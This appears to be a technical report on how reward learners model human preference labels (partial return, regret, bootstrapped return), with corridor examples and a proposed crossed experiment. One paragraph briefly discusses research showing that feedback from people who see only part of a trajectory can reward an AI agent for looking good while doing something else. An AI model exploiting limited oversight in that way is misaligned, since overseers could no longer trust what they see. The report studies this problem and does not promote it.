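5. The best actions under the new reward are therefore those with the highest $A^*$, which are also the best actions under the true reward. The two reward functions have the same set of optimal policies.

In the corridor, an agent that walks right from any state gets a reward of 0 at every step. An agent that steps left from state 2 loses 2 points and cannot regain them, because no reward is above 0.

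Step 5 assumes that a policy is optimal whenever each of its actions is a best action. This holds with discounting, but it can fail at $\gamma = 1$ if the agent can repeat a loop whose rewards sum to zero. For example, an agent may be able to wait for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 5. Waiting has an action value of 5, because the agent can still leave afterwards, so both actions have an advantage of zero. But an agent that waits forever never collects the 5. The delivery worlds can contain such loops between neighbouring bonus cells, because the bonus cancels the cost of the step. Computing the advantages with a discount factor slightly below 1 removes the tie, and Knox and colleagues used 0.999 in value iteration.

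Step 4 also shows why the learner's discount factor stops mattering. It multiplies the value of the next state, and that value is zero. In the earlier choice between 5 points now and 8 points on the next step, a regret teacher with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives taking the 5 an advantage of −2.2 and waiting an advantage of 0. A learner that plans with these advantages waits, even if it uses $\gamma = 0.1$. With the true rewards and $\gamma = 0.1$, it would value the later reward at 0.8 and take the 5. The teacher's discount factor still matters because it determines the advantages.

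The best action in each state already has the highest score, so the agent doesn't need to plan. It can simply take the highest-scoring action in its current state. Knox and colleagues recommend this when the labels do come from regret, because running a reinforcement-learning algorithm on the scores uses computation and practice in the environment to find a policy the learner already has.

### The link to reward shaping

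Reward shaping means adding extra rewards that guide an agent towards good behaviour. Added carelessly, they can change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by assigning a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and paying the agent for changes in it:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change always preserves the set of optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result. The optimal policies stay the same because the potentials cancel, as they did when the regret formula was shortened for deterministic tasks. Over a complete run, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is zero at the end of the task, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$.

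Any potential is safe, but Ng and colleagues singled out one as especially helpful, the optimal state value itself. With $\Phi = V^*$, the shaped reward is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. In a deterministic task this is exactly the optimal advantage, as the corridor shows:

| Step | True reward | $V^*$ before | $V^*$ after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from 1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
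| Right from 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Right from 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left from 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Left from 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Left from 1, into the wall | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

In a task with random transitions, the shaped reward of a single step also depends on which next state occurs, and $A^*$ is the average of that reward over the possible next states.

The true reward is −1 for every step in the corridor, so an agent has to explore to find out which steps lead to the goal. The shaped reward identifies a mistake as soon as the agent makes it. Ng and colleagues wrote that this potential leaves "a particularly easy value function to learn", because the value of every state is then zero.

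Knox and colleagues checked whether this helps in practice with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values by trial and error. They ran it in 100 grid worlds, using as the reward either the ground truth, the exact optimal advantage, or an approximation of that advantage learned from 100,000 noiseless regret labels. Q-learning improved fastest with the exact advantage, followed by the learned one and then the ground truth, and both differences were significant (p < 0.00003). The set-up probably contributed to the gap, because the researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings on learned advantage functions and started all action values at zero, which is already the right value for every optimal action when the reward is $A^*$.

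### The constant that the labels leave open

The proof requires the maximum to be exactly zero in every state, which the labels may not guarantee. As with partial-return labels, adding a constant $c$ to every entry of $g$ doesn't change the preferences between segments of equal length, so the labels determine the advantage function only up to an additive constant.

In the corridor, any $c$ below 1 is harmless. Above 1, the agent earns a positive reward by bumping into the wall or by stepping right and then back left, so it does best by never reaching the goal. The threshold is the same for the true reward, because at $\gamma = 1$ shaping doesn't change the total reward of a loop, which ends at the same potential it started from.

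Comparisons with segments that finish early can determine the constant, provided the learner treats steps after the end as having zero reward. With limited labels, the highest learned reward across actions can still differ from zero by a different amount in each state, and these errors may lead the agent to seek or avoid the end of the task.

### The reverse pairing

Now suppose a partial-return teacher supplies the labels and the learner assumes they reflect regret. The derivation below is original to this report, but it relies only on the proof above.

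A regret learner also fits scores to labels, but its scores must be the optimal advantages of some candidate reward function $\hat r$, so their maximum is zero in every state. Conversely, if any function $g(s,a)$ with a maximum of zero in every state is used as the reward, then by steps 1 to 4 all state values are zero and the optimal advantage is $g$ itself. A regret learner can therefore express exactly those functions whose maximum is zero in every state, whereas a partial-return learner with a full table can express any function of state and action.

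For one-step segments, a perfect fit to partial-return labels requires

$$g(s,a) = r(s,a) + c$$

with the same $c$ for every state and action. The maximum of $g$ in a state is then the best immediate reward there plus $c$, and it can be zero everywhere only if the best immediate reward is the same in every state. Few tasks meet this condition. If an agent receives 50 for reaching a goal and −1 for every other step, the best immediate reward is 50 next to the goal and −1 elsewhere, so a regret learner can't fit the labels no matter how many it has.

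Random rewards are a second obstacle because a partial-return teacher prefers a winning gamble to a losing one, while a regret learner has to give the same decision the same score whatever its outcome.

Even a perfect fit can be useless, as the corridor shows. Every step there has a reward of −1, so the corridor meets the condition if the segments include no steps after the end. With $c = 1$, every action has a fitted advantage of zero, so every policy counts as optimal, including one that bumps into the wall forever. More generally, whenever a perfect fit to one-step labels exists, the fitted advantages are the immediate rewards plus a constant. The learner then picks the action with the largest immediate reward, regardless of what happens later.

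Adding zero-reward steps at the goal makes the labels more informative, but the regret learner can't use this information properly. Suppose the teacher compares one-step segments consisting of the six possible corridor steps and a zero-reward step at the goal, with every pair appearing equally often. It prefers the goal step to each corridor step with probability 0.73 and has no preference among the corridor steps. A partial-return learner fits these labels exactly by assigning a reward of 0 to the goal step and −1 to each corridor step. Planning with these rewards moves the agent right, because the −1 rewards stop at the goal.

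A regret learner has to give at least one action in each of the three states a score of zero, the same score as the goal step. Its best fit gives one action in each state zero and the other about −0.23. The labels don't indicate which action should get the zero, so there are $2^3 = 8$ equally good solutions, and only one of them sends the agent right from all three states. Segments long enough to reach the goal from every state would help to separate right from left, but at least one action in each state would still have to score zero.

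Knox and colleagues imposed much the same restriction by hand on a learner that assumed partial return. After fitting the scores to regret labels, they subtracted each state's largest score from all the scores in that state, so that the maximum in every state was zero. In 90 small grid worlds, an agent that used the shifted scores as rewards performed exactly as well as one that took the highest-scoring action. They advise against the adjustment in practice because the labels may come from partial return, and the adjustment could then change the optimal policies. In the corridor, for example, it would turn the correct reward of −1 per step into zero everywhere.

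### Which mismatch should cost more

Given these results, a regret learner should lose more from partial-return labels than a partial-return learner loses from regret labels. With unlimited labels and a full table, the partial-return learner can fit a regret teacher perfectly, and it keeps the optimal policies once the constant is fixed. A regret learner usually can't fit a partial-return teacher, and where it can, it tends to become short-sighted. The loss on the single corridor pair is consistent with this prediction.

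A partial-return learner may do better with regret labels than with labels from a partial-return teacher. In the earlier gamble with a prize of 11 or 9, noiseless partial-return labels were the same for both prizes. With noiseless regret labels, the learner gives winning and losing the same reward. That reward is higher than the safe action's when the prize is 11 and lower when it is 9, so the learner makes the right choice in both cases.

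The prediction concerns unlimited data, so it may not hold for small datasets, or for a regret learner that only approximates optimal values. If all the pairs in a deterministic task start in the same state and run to the end, the teachers give identical labels, so neither mismatch does any harm. A partial-return learner can also lose its edge if its reward function is too simple to represent the advantages.

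In a related experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained volunteers to judge segments of the delivery task by either partial return or regret, then fitted a partial-return learner to their labels. The learner often failed to find near-optimal behaviour from the partial-return group's labels, but it learned good reward functions from the regret group's. The researchers suggest that it may have recovered an advantage function from the regret labels, but leave testing this to future work.

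This is probably not the whole explanation. Their learner represented reward as a weighted sum of features, which may not be able to reproduce an advantage function. A noiseless regret model also predicted only about 75% of the labels from the volunteers trained on regret, so these people were far from perfect regret teachers. The unknown constant also affects both kinds of labels. When the researchers added 50 synthetic comparisons in which one segment reached the goal early and the other did not end, the partial-return learner improved on every group's labels, so the lack of such pairs explains at least part of its poor results.

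### One-step comparisons of chatbot responses

Knox and colleagues also use the theorem to reinterpret how developers fine-tune chatbots. In their description, the state is the conversation so far and an action is a complete response. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt, so each response is a one-step segment. The developers fit a score $g(s,a)$ to these comparisons and call it a reward. They then train the model to produce high-scoring responses, treating each response as a separate decision.

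Under the partial-return model, this last step is hard to justify. Maximising only the immediate reward amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$, but rewards in a sequential task are supposed to be summed, and an early response can affect the rest of a conversation. Knox and colleagues call the choice of $\gamma = 0$ unexplained for systems that hold conversations, such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow. The comparisons can't justify it either, because one-step partial-return labels are the same for every discount factor.

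The same procedure is consistent under the regret model. If raters judge a response by how much value it loses compared with the best possible response, the fitted score approximates the optimal advantage. Choosing the response with the highest score is then correct for the whole conversation, whatever the discount factor. For example, a clarifying question can have a low immediate reward but a high optimal advantage, because it may lead to a better answer later.

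Developers often train a model to write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with no reward until the last token. Knox and colleagues treat this token-by-token writing as a separate problem within the choice of a single response. The user doesn't interact with the model during it, so it doesn't affect their argument about the conversation as a whole.

The two readings lead to different advice for adding up scores over several turns. Under partial return, the developer would have to pick a discount factor without any information from the comparisons. Under regret, Knox and colleagues would fit a reward function with a regret-based learner, which requires a differentiable approximation of the optimal advantage that changes as the reward changes. They acknowledge that this is a research problem for large models. Summing the existing scores would be risky because raters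 compare only responses to the same prompt, so the labels leave a separate unknown constant for each prompt. These constants make no difference when choosing between two responses to one prompt, but over several turns they could arbitrarily favour longer or shorter conversations.

This account is an interpretation that Knox and colleagues did not test on a language model; all their experiments used grid worlds. Running the standard procedure can't show which reading is right, because the code, the learned scores and the chosen responses are the same under both. Knox and colleagues argue for the regret reading from its consistency and from earlier evidence that people judge segments of a simple driving game more by regret than by partial return. A direct test would need comparisons in which the more immediately useful response has a worse effect on later turns.

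*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in subject, but it tests a training method, RePO. RePO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward function. It also defines regret differently. Optimal advantage assumes that the agent acts optimally after the step in question, while RePO assumes that the agent continues with the policy that generated the text.

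For general instructions, they took four models' responses to each of about 16,000 prompts, had GPT-5-mini score them, and paired the best response with one of the other three. For mathematics, they made more than 60,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Neither dataset has a teacher that judges by regret, or a known reward function for scoring the result. Both compare complete responses to the same prompt, and adding text to a prompt involves no randomness in the transitions. If the response ends the task, partial return and optimal-advantage regret give identical preferences on such pairs, so the labels couldn't show which of the two a judge had used.

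The benchmark results are also inconclusive. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RePO won 36.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of response quality, compared with 23.9% for DPO. But KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of gains and losses, reached 34.7%, and with a 4-billion-parameter model it beat RePO on all five mathematics benchmarks. In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and a variant of it, and the tuned learning rate was ten times the one used for the other methods.

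Kim and colleagues did include incomplete text in one experiment, where they removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and labelled the complete versions as better. With the smaller model, adding these labels raised DPO's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. They conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for complete solutions. Their definition of regret can produce this preference because the policy that continues a shortened solution may make a mistake. Optimal-advantage regret would not, because a sequence of optimal steps still has zero regret after its end is cut off. A partial-return teacher that rewards the correct answer would prefer the complete version.

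## Teachers who count expected future reward, and teachers with false beliefs

A regret teacher computes its scores from the task's true transitions, but a person watching a robot often doesn't know where an action will lead. Marklund and Van Roy designed bootstrapped return for judges who look ahead but may be wrong about what comes next.

The main example is a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible and loses one point per step. Segment A is a single step that ends at the left edge, and segment B is two steps toward the treasure. The partial return is −1 for A and −2 for B, so a judge who goes by partial return favours A whatever they believe about the grid. Most people would probably pick B. They would pick A only if they thought the grid wrapped around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappeared on the right.

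Regret does account for such beliefs, but a learner that assumes people judge by regret has to treat them as correct. Suppose the person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around and so picks A. A regret learner that uses the true grid can fit this choice only by assigning a large reward to going left, which the person never wanted.

### How the model separates goals from beliefs

Bootstrapped return counts the reward $r$ at every step of a segment but the judge's estimate $V$ of future reward only at the end. When two segments end in the same state, the judge's preference between them therefore depends only on the rewards. Preferences between segments with different end states then show how much reward the judge expects from each state. A false belief changes $V$ but not $r$.

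Marklund and Van Roy make this precise in what they call an alignment theorem, which links two sets of preferences. One ranks whole futures, meaning probability distributions over infinite trajectories, and represents what the person ultimately wants. The other ranks segments, which are all a researcher can show to a person. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. Some reward function represents the person's ranking of futures. The person prefers the future with the higher expected return, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.
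2. The person compares segments by imagining how each would continue. They have one policy and one set of transition probabilities in mind, and they prefer the segment whose imagined future they prefer. Neither has to be accurate.

Under these assumptions, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all the person's preferences between segments, and in any pair that does so, $r$ ranks futures as the person does. A learner that fits every preference therefore can't have found the wrong goals, however odd the beliefs in $V$ are. The labels determine $r$ up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. The constant doesn't change how $r$ ranks infinite futures, because it is added at every step of each one, including the steps after reaching a goal.

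The second assumption requires that the long-run share of time in each state of the imagined process not depend on the starting point, so the person has to believe that the effects of any segment fade. This excludes someone who believes that a crash is permanent and that a careful driver never crashes. The theorem also applies only if the person has preferences between all sequences of states and actions, of every length, including sequences that the environment can't produce.

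### Two simulated judges on a grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the approach with two synthetic teachers on a 5-by-5 grid. Both teachers had a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere, so the goal was for the robot to reach that corner and stay there. One teacher had ordinary beliefs about the walls. The other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so it placed a high value on all the corners. Each teacher compared random segments of length 3 and chose between them with logistic noise. The learner fitted separate tables for $r$ and $V$.

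The learner recovered the shared reward function from either teacher's labels. It needed about 15,000 labels to reach a root mean squared error of 0.1, measured with the learned rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That accuracy is modest, because guessing zero in all 25 cells would give an error of 0.2. The researchers had made the task harder by removing pairs that ended in the same state. Learning slowed further when they multiplied the teacher's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8, and sped up when all segments ended in the same state.

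This matched test shows that a learner can cope with a teacher's false beliefs if it has the right preference model. Marklund and Van Roy measured the error in the learned reward function but didn't report how well a policy trained on it would perform.

### Nine combinations of teacher and learner

The table restates Marklund and Van Roy's theoretical results for unlimited labels. It uses "regret", which is the negative of what they call "cumulative advantage". A learner succeeds if its reward function ranks policies as the person would, and "can fail" means only that success isn't guaranteed.

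| Teacher judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Succeeds | Can fail | Succeeds |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Regret, false beliefs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Bootstrapped return, any beliefs | Can fail | Can fail | Succeeds |

**Partial-return teacher.** The matched learner succeeds because its data can include comparisons that were unavailable in the earlier gamble, where noiseless partial-return labels were the same for a prize of 11 and a prize of 9. Marklund and Van Roy allow segments of any length and content, so the teacher could compare a win followed by a loss with two safe actions. The win and loss sum to 1 if the prize is 11 and to −1 if it is 9, so the label would distinguish the two prizes. No such segment exists in the actual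 task, which ends after one gamble.

A bootstrapped-return learner also succeeds because it can set $V$ to zero everywhere, which turns its model into partial return. A regret learner can fail because it becomes short-sighted, as the previous section explained. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, staying in a good state brings a small penalty on every step, while moving to a bad state brings no penalty at first but a penalty of one point on the next step. The labels on single steps favour moving, so the learner gives that action the higher advantage and leaves the good state.

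If a regret teacher is right about the transitions, a partial-return learner recovers the optimal advantages, and using these as rewards preserves the optimal policies. A bootstrapped-return learner can also recover them if $V$ is set to zero, and a regret learner can look for a reward function that produces them. Marklund and Van Roy extend the result to a teacher that judges by the advantages of some other policy. Using those advantages as rewards shifts every policy's value from a given state by the same amount, so the policies keep their order.

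All three learners fail when the teacher has false beliefs. For example, in the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, a teacher might believe that a step left from state 1 leads around to the goal. It would then value states 1, 2 and 3 at −1, −2 and −1, which gives a step left from state 1 an advantage of 0 and a step right an advantage of −2. Each learner can reproduce these scores exactly, and the resulting agent walks into the wall forever. More labels would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong scores.

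This example requires a judge who still thinks the step leads to the goal after seeing the agent hit the wall. Marklund and Van Roy suggest, as an extension, modelling people who revise their beliefs as they watch.

**Bootstrapped-return teacher.** With the same false belief, a bootstrapped-return teacher scores the bump into the wall at −1 − 1 = −2 and the step right from state 1 at −1 − 2 = −3, so it too prefers the bump, with probability 0.73. But a learner with the matching model can attribute this preference to the high value the teacher assigns to state 1, keep the reward at −1 per step and plan a route to the right using the true transitions.

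A partial-return learner can only explain these expectations as part of the reward. Marklund and Van Roy show that the reward it learns then depends on which pairs the experimenter selects. In their example, action $a$ has a reward of 0 and action $a'$ has a reward of 0.5. One segment shows $a$ leading to a state worth 1, and the other shows $a'$ leading to a state worth −1. Adding each action's reward to the value of the next state gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so the teacher prefers the first segment 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough, the learner ranks $a$ above $a'$, even though $a'$ has the higher reward. This can happen even when the teacher's value estimates are correct.

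A regret learner can also fail on bootstrapped-return labels. If the teacher expects zero future reward from every state, its labels are the same as partial-return labels, so the example of the good and bad states applies again.

### An agent that never finishes

The corridor shows how a partial-return learner can fail on bootstrapped-return labels even when the teacher's beliefs are perfect. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and every other step gives −1, so states 1, 2 and 3 are worth 8, 9 and 10. The teacher compares one-step segments from all the states and scores each segment by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to.

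| Step | True reward | Value after | Bootstrapped return | Value before | Negated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from 1 | −1 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Right from 2 | −1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Right from 3, into the goal | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Left from 3 | −1 | 9 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Left from 2 | −1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Left from 1, into the wall | −1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | −1 |

A learner that assumes partial return can fit these labels perfectly by treating the bootstrapped returns as rewards. The learned reward is 9 points for moving from 2 to 3 and 8 for moving back, so the agent gains 17 points on each round trip. Entering the goal gives 10 points once and ends the task. The agent therefore walks back and forth forever, losing 2 points of true reward on each round trip.

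Each score is the optimal action value $Q^*$, so the best action in every state has the highest score, and an agent that took the highest-scoring action would walk straight to the goal. But each score already includes the 10 points at the goal, so an agent that adds the scores up collects those points again on every pass.

Regret avoids this double counting by subtracting the value of the state where the step began. Moving from 2 to 3 then scores 0 and moving back scores −2, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it does under the true reward.

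An experimenter could easily miss the problem. A planner that discounts heavily, with $\gamma$ below about 0.18, still reaches the goal because it gives little weight to the points from later trips. Equal-length comparisons also leave a constant in the scores undetermined, which can hide the loop. If the learner happens to subtract more than 8.5 from every score, the round trip is no longer worth making and the agent reaches the goal.

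Adding comparisons with zero-reward steps after the episode ends helped the partial-return learner of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, but it hurts here. The teacher scores a step after the goal at 0 and entering the goal at 10, so the learner has to keep the scores in the table, and with those scores the loop yields positive reward.

Even a learner that assumes bootstrapped return isn't guaranteed to avoid the loop if it is trained only on one-step segments. From the labels on those segments, it can learn the sum of the reward and the next state's value, but not how to divide the sum between them. The true $r$ and $V^*$ fit perfectly, but so does assigning the whole sum to $r$ and setting $V$ to zero. In this corridor, two-step segments that include steps after the end resolve the ambiguity, because the reward then counts twice and the value once.

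### Treating means as ends

Marklund and Van Roy examined this failure further with Alex Infanger in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which the person wants because they lead to something else. In the corridor, reaching the goal is the terminal goal and reaching state 3 is only instrumental. A learner that mistakes value for reward treats both as terminal.

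Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$. The reward there is −1, and the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number $M$. From the terminal goal it returns to the common state. The researchers judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run.

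They illustrate it with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$. The best policy always moves on, and a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per step. If the optimal values are used as rewards, with the common state at 0, the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. A full cycle then gives about 2.1 points per step, while staying at the instrumental goal gives 16.8 per step. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 on every step, the lowest average possible in this task.

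The learner doesn't have to confuse the two completely. The researchers define conflation as a learned reward function equivalent to

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

up to a positive multiplier and a constant, where $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. With the numbers above, $\beta = 0.13$ is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. Their first theorem covers smaller degrees. If $\beta$ stays above some fixed positive level, the agent gets the worst average reward whenever $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The task may have to be quite extreme, though. For a level of 0.1, their proof uses $M$ above 900 and $\epsilon$ below 1/30, which is sufficient but may be more than necessary.

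A second theorem connects this to reward learning. The teacher judges by bootstrapped return with the correct $V^*$, but the learner assumes the teacher judges by partial return. Each pair shows two single transitions from the same state, and the pairs together link all the states. With unlimited labels, the learned reward function equals $V^*$ plus a constant, so the learner completely conflates reward with optimal value. In the three-state task with $\epsilon = 1/15$, this learned reward function leads to the worst policy for any $M$ above about 1.08.

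The proof depends on the learner adding up the rewards of both states in a transition, the one the agent leaves and the one it reaches. If it counted only the state the agent left, the two segments in a pair would always tie, because they start in the same state, and the learner would learn nothing from the labels. The exact result also holds only for single transitions. With longer segments, the researchers expect a mixture of reward and value, which is why the theorem on partial conflation matters.

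They expect the problem in tasks where an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily linger in states with high value and low reward. In the corridor, for example, the agent can enter the goal only once but can return to state 3 any number of times. Their real example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

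The game resembles the theory, but it doesn't confirm that the labels followed bootstrapped return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They ran no reward-learning experiment, so it is unknown how often the failure occurs with a limited number of labels.

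### Beliefs about the agent and about what it did

A judge can know the environment perfectly and still misjudge the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the regret model that replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the judge expects the agent to follow after training. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. A judge who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and an imperfect car that learns from this preference may drive off the cliff.

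Dandekar and colleagues define a judge's ideal belief as the one whose labels lead to the best trained policy. With unlimited noiseless labels and an agent that can learn any policy, the ideal belief is that the agent behaves optimally, as the regret model assumes. With fewer labels or a limited agent, a different belief may be better. In their synthetic experiments, assuming an optimal agent was often not the best choice, and the best results usually came from beliefs close to the ideal. In a human study, they also found that simple interventions could change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, and their preferences along with them.

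Marklund and Van Roy's result on the advantages of other policies suggests that errors about the agent are less serious than errors about the world, at least in theory. If a judge underestimates the agent but knows the true transitions, a partial-return learner with unlimited labels can still find the optimal policy by planning with the learned scores. Simply taking the highest-scoring action isn't enough, because that action is best only for an agent that goes on to behave as the judge expects. Planning doesn't help an agent that can't carry out the plan, like the car on the cliff road.

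In SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, judges estimate how well the current policy would continue. SP3O shows each pair of segments to several judges and applies the logistic formula in reverse to convert the share of votes into a difference in bootstrapped return. It then uses these differences directly to make the actions in the better segment more likely. Because it never turns the labels into a reward function or plans with learned scores, it also avoids the loop in the corridor.

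All these models assume that the judge sees what the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who see only part of a trajectory, and whose feedback can therefore reward an agent for looking good while it does something else. Marklund and Van Roy leave this problem aside. As a possible remedy, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what the person thinks the agent did and applying the feedback to that imagined behaviour. The proposal is theoretical and requires a good model of the person's beliefs.

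There is little theory on how much damage a judge's false beliefs do with a finite number of labels. Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound on the lost return, starting with the case in which the judge's belief differs from the ideal at a single state and action. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error in a learned reward function, but in its analysis the learner holds the mistaken beliefs, since it has to infer hidden states from an imperfect model. The judges follow the summed-reward model correctly, so the bound doesn't cover a judge who is wrong about the world.

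## Running the crossed experiment in small worlds and finding its failures

Theoretical results about which reward function a mismatched learner reaches assume unlimited labels, but a real experiment has a few thousand labels, an optimiser that may stop early and often a reward function with only a handful of weights. Small grid worlds are good for testing how much these limits matter, because the experimenter can compute $V^*$ and $Q^*$ almost exactly and so knows that the regret teacher makes no mistakes.

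### The procedure

In a crossed design, every teacher labels the same segment pairs and every learner fits every set of labels. Two teachers and two learners therefore give four reward functions per world. The steps below follow the experiments that Knox and colleagues ran in 2022:

1. Generate many worlds with different layouts and rewards, and solve each one under its ground-truth reward.
2. Draw the segment pairs for each world once and save them. Include some segments that reach the end of the task early and continue with zero-reward steps.
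3. Let each teacher label every saved pair, so that the datasets differ only in their labels.
4. Fit each learner to each set of labels.
5. Find the best policy for each learned reward function and score it with the ground-truth reward.
6. Compare the scores world by world.

The pairs have to stay fixed because a misspecified learner's result depends on which pairs it sees. Stochastic labels also add chance variation. If two teachers each pick $\sigma_1$ with probability 0.5 and sample separately, they will disagree half the time by chance alone. The experimenter can avoid this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each pair and having each teacher pick $\sigma_1$ if the number is below its own probability. Knox and colleagues don't describe doing this, but it takes almost no extra work.

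Some policies never finish the task, and Knox and colleagues mention that these can score −1,000 or −10,000 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1. One such score would dominate an average over 100 worlds, so they raised every score below −1 to −1 before averaging. They did the same in 2022 before running Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which take the difference between two learners' scores in each world, rank the differences by size and check whether the large ones mostly favour the same learner. Pairing the scores by world keeps variation in the worlds' difficulty from hiding differences between learners.

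Four combinations allow several comparisons, which answer different questions. Write $S(T,L)$ for the score of learner $L$ on labels from teacher $T$, with R for regret and P for partial return. Someone who already has a set of labels needs to know the cost of choosing the wrong learner for them:

$$\text{cost on regret labels} = S(R,R) - S(R,P), \qquad \text{cost on partial-return labels} = S(P,P) - S(P,R)$$

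To measure a learner's sensitivity to its teacher, the experimenter instead holds the learner fixed and subtracts across teachers, as in $S(R,R) - S(P,R)$. Comparing $S(R,P)$ with $S(P,R)$ changes both the teacher and the learner, so it can't show by itself which one caused a difference.

### The crossed experiment in 100 worlds

Knox and colleagues ran the crossed design in an appendix to the 2022 paper, adding the two mismatched combinations to their matched test in 100 delivery worlds. They only plotted the results and gave no table or significance tests for the mismatched combinations. The accompanying text makes three statements, though. Each learner did best on labels from its own teacher, the regret learner on regret labels did best overall, and the partial-return learner on regret labels beat the regret learner on partial-return labels. Together these put all four combinations in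 order:

| Labels from | Regret learner | Partial-return learner |
|---|---|---|
| Regret teacher | 1st | 3rd |
| Partial-return teacher | 4th | 2nd |

For either teacher, the matching learner did better. Mismatched labels hurt the regret learner more than the partial-return learner. The regret learner scored higher when each learner had matching labels, $S(R,R) > S(P,P)$, and lower when each had mismatched labels, $S(P,R) < S(R,P)$. The theory for unlimited labels predicted this, because a regret learner usually can't fit partial-return labels at all.

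The ranking doesn't show whether choosing the wrong learner lowers the score more on regret labels or on partial-return labels. For example, scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.80 and 0.78 would fit the ranking, with a drop of 0.16 on regret labels and 0.13 on partial-return labels. If the third score were 0.79 and the last 0.70, the ranking would be the same, but the drops would be 0.17 and 0.21. Publishing the plotted values would settle the question.

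The partial-return learner did worse on regret labels than on labels from a partial-return teacher. In theory it can do better on regret labels, as in the gamble with a prize of 11 or 9, but that particular advantage requires random outcomes, which these worlds don't have.

Knox and colleagues suggest that learning with the regret model may be more sensitive to a teacher that deviates from it. This doesn't worry them because people don't seem to judge by partial return, but people don't follow regret exactly either. When the researchers fitted a weighted sum of start value, partial return and end value to their human labels, the scaled weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Regret would require −1, 1 and 1, so people gave the start value about half the weight that regret gives it. A third teacher with the fitted weights would be easy to add to a crossed experiment and would test a deviation that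 people actually show.

### Other differences between the learners

The two learners in this experiment differ in more than their preference models. The regret learner needs its prepared set of policies and a model of how actions change the state. The partial-return learner needs neither until it starts planning.

Knox and colleagues built the set by drawing random weights for the reward function, computing the optimal policy for each draw and keeping each new policy. They stopped after 300 duplicates in a row. For the delivery task they later showed to people, this gave 70 reward functions. They left out any policy that was optimal for the true reward. However, they drew the weights from nine values, from −50 to 50, which include every possible true reward value in the 100 worlds except −5, and no others. The regret learner therefore had useful information about the size of the rewards that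 the partial-return learner did not get.

In a world with a few dozen cells, an experimenter can largely remove this difference by solving the task again for each candidate reward function. Where that takes too long, the experimenter can repeat the experiment with several sets of policies, some drawn from quite different reward values, to see how much the hint helps.

The form of the reward function is another problem. Knox and colleagues represented reward as a weighted sum of features, with six weights in the delivery task. The true reward has this form, so the partial-return learner can express it exactly. But an optimal advantage function depends on where the agent is relative to the goal, which six weights usually can't express. So when this learner is trained on regret labels, it usually can't recover the function that theory says it should.

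Good behaviour from a learner with few weights is weak evidence that it has learned the advantages. Suppose a learner in the corridor has one weight for the step into the goal and another for all other steps. A regret teacher compares one-step segments, including a zero-reward step after the end, and every pair appears equally often. The best fit gives 0 to the goal step and about −0.84 to every other step. Planning with these weights takes the agent right from every state, which is correct. But in states 1 and 2 right and left have identical scores, so an agent that took the highest-scoring action without planning would have to guess.

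Knox and colleagues mention that each transition could instead have its own weight, which would require more labels because nothing learned in one state carries over to another. Running both versions would separate the effect of the preference model from the effect of a coarse reward function.

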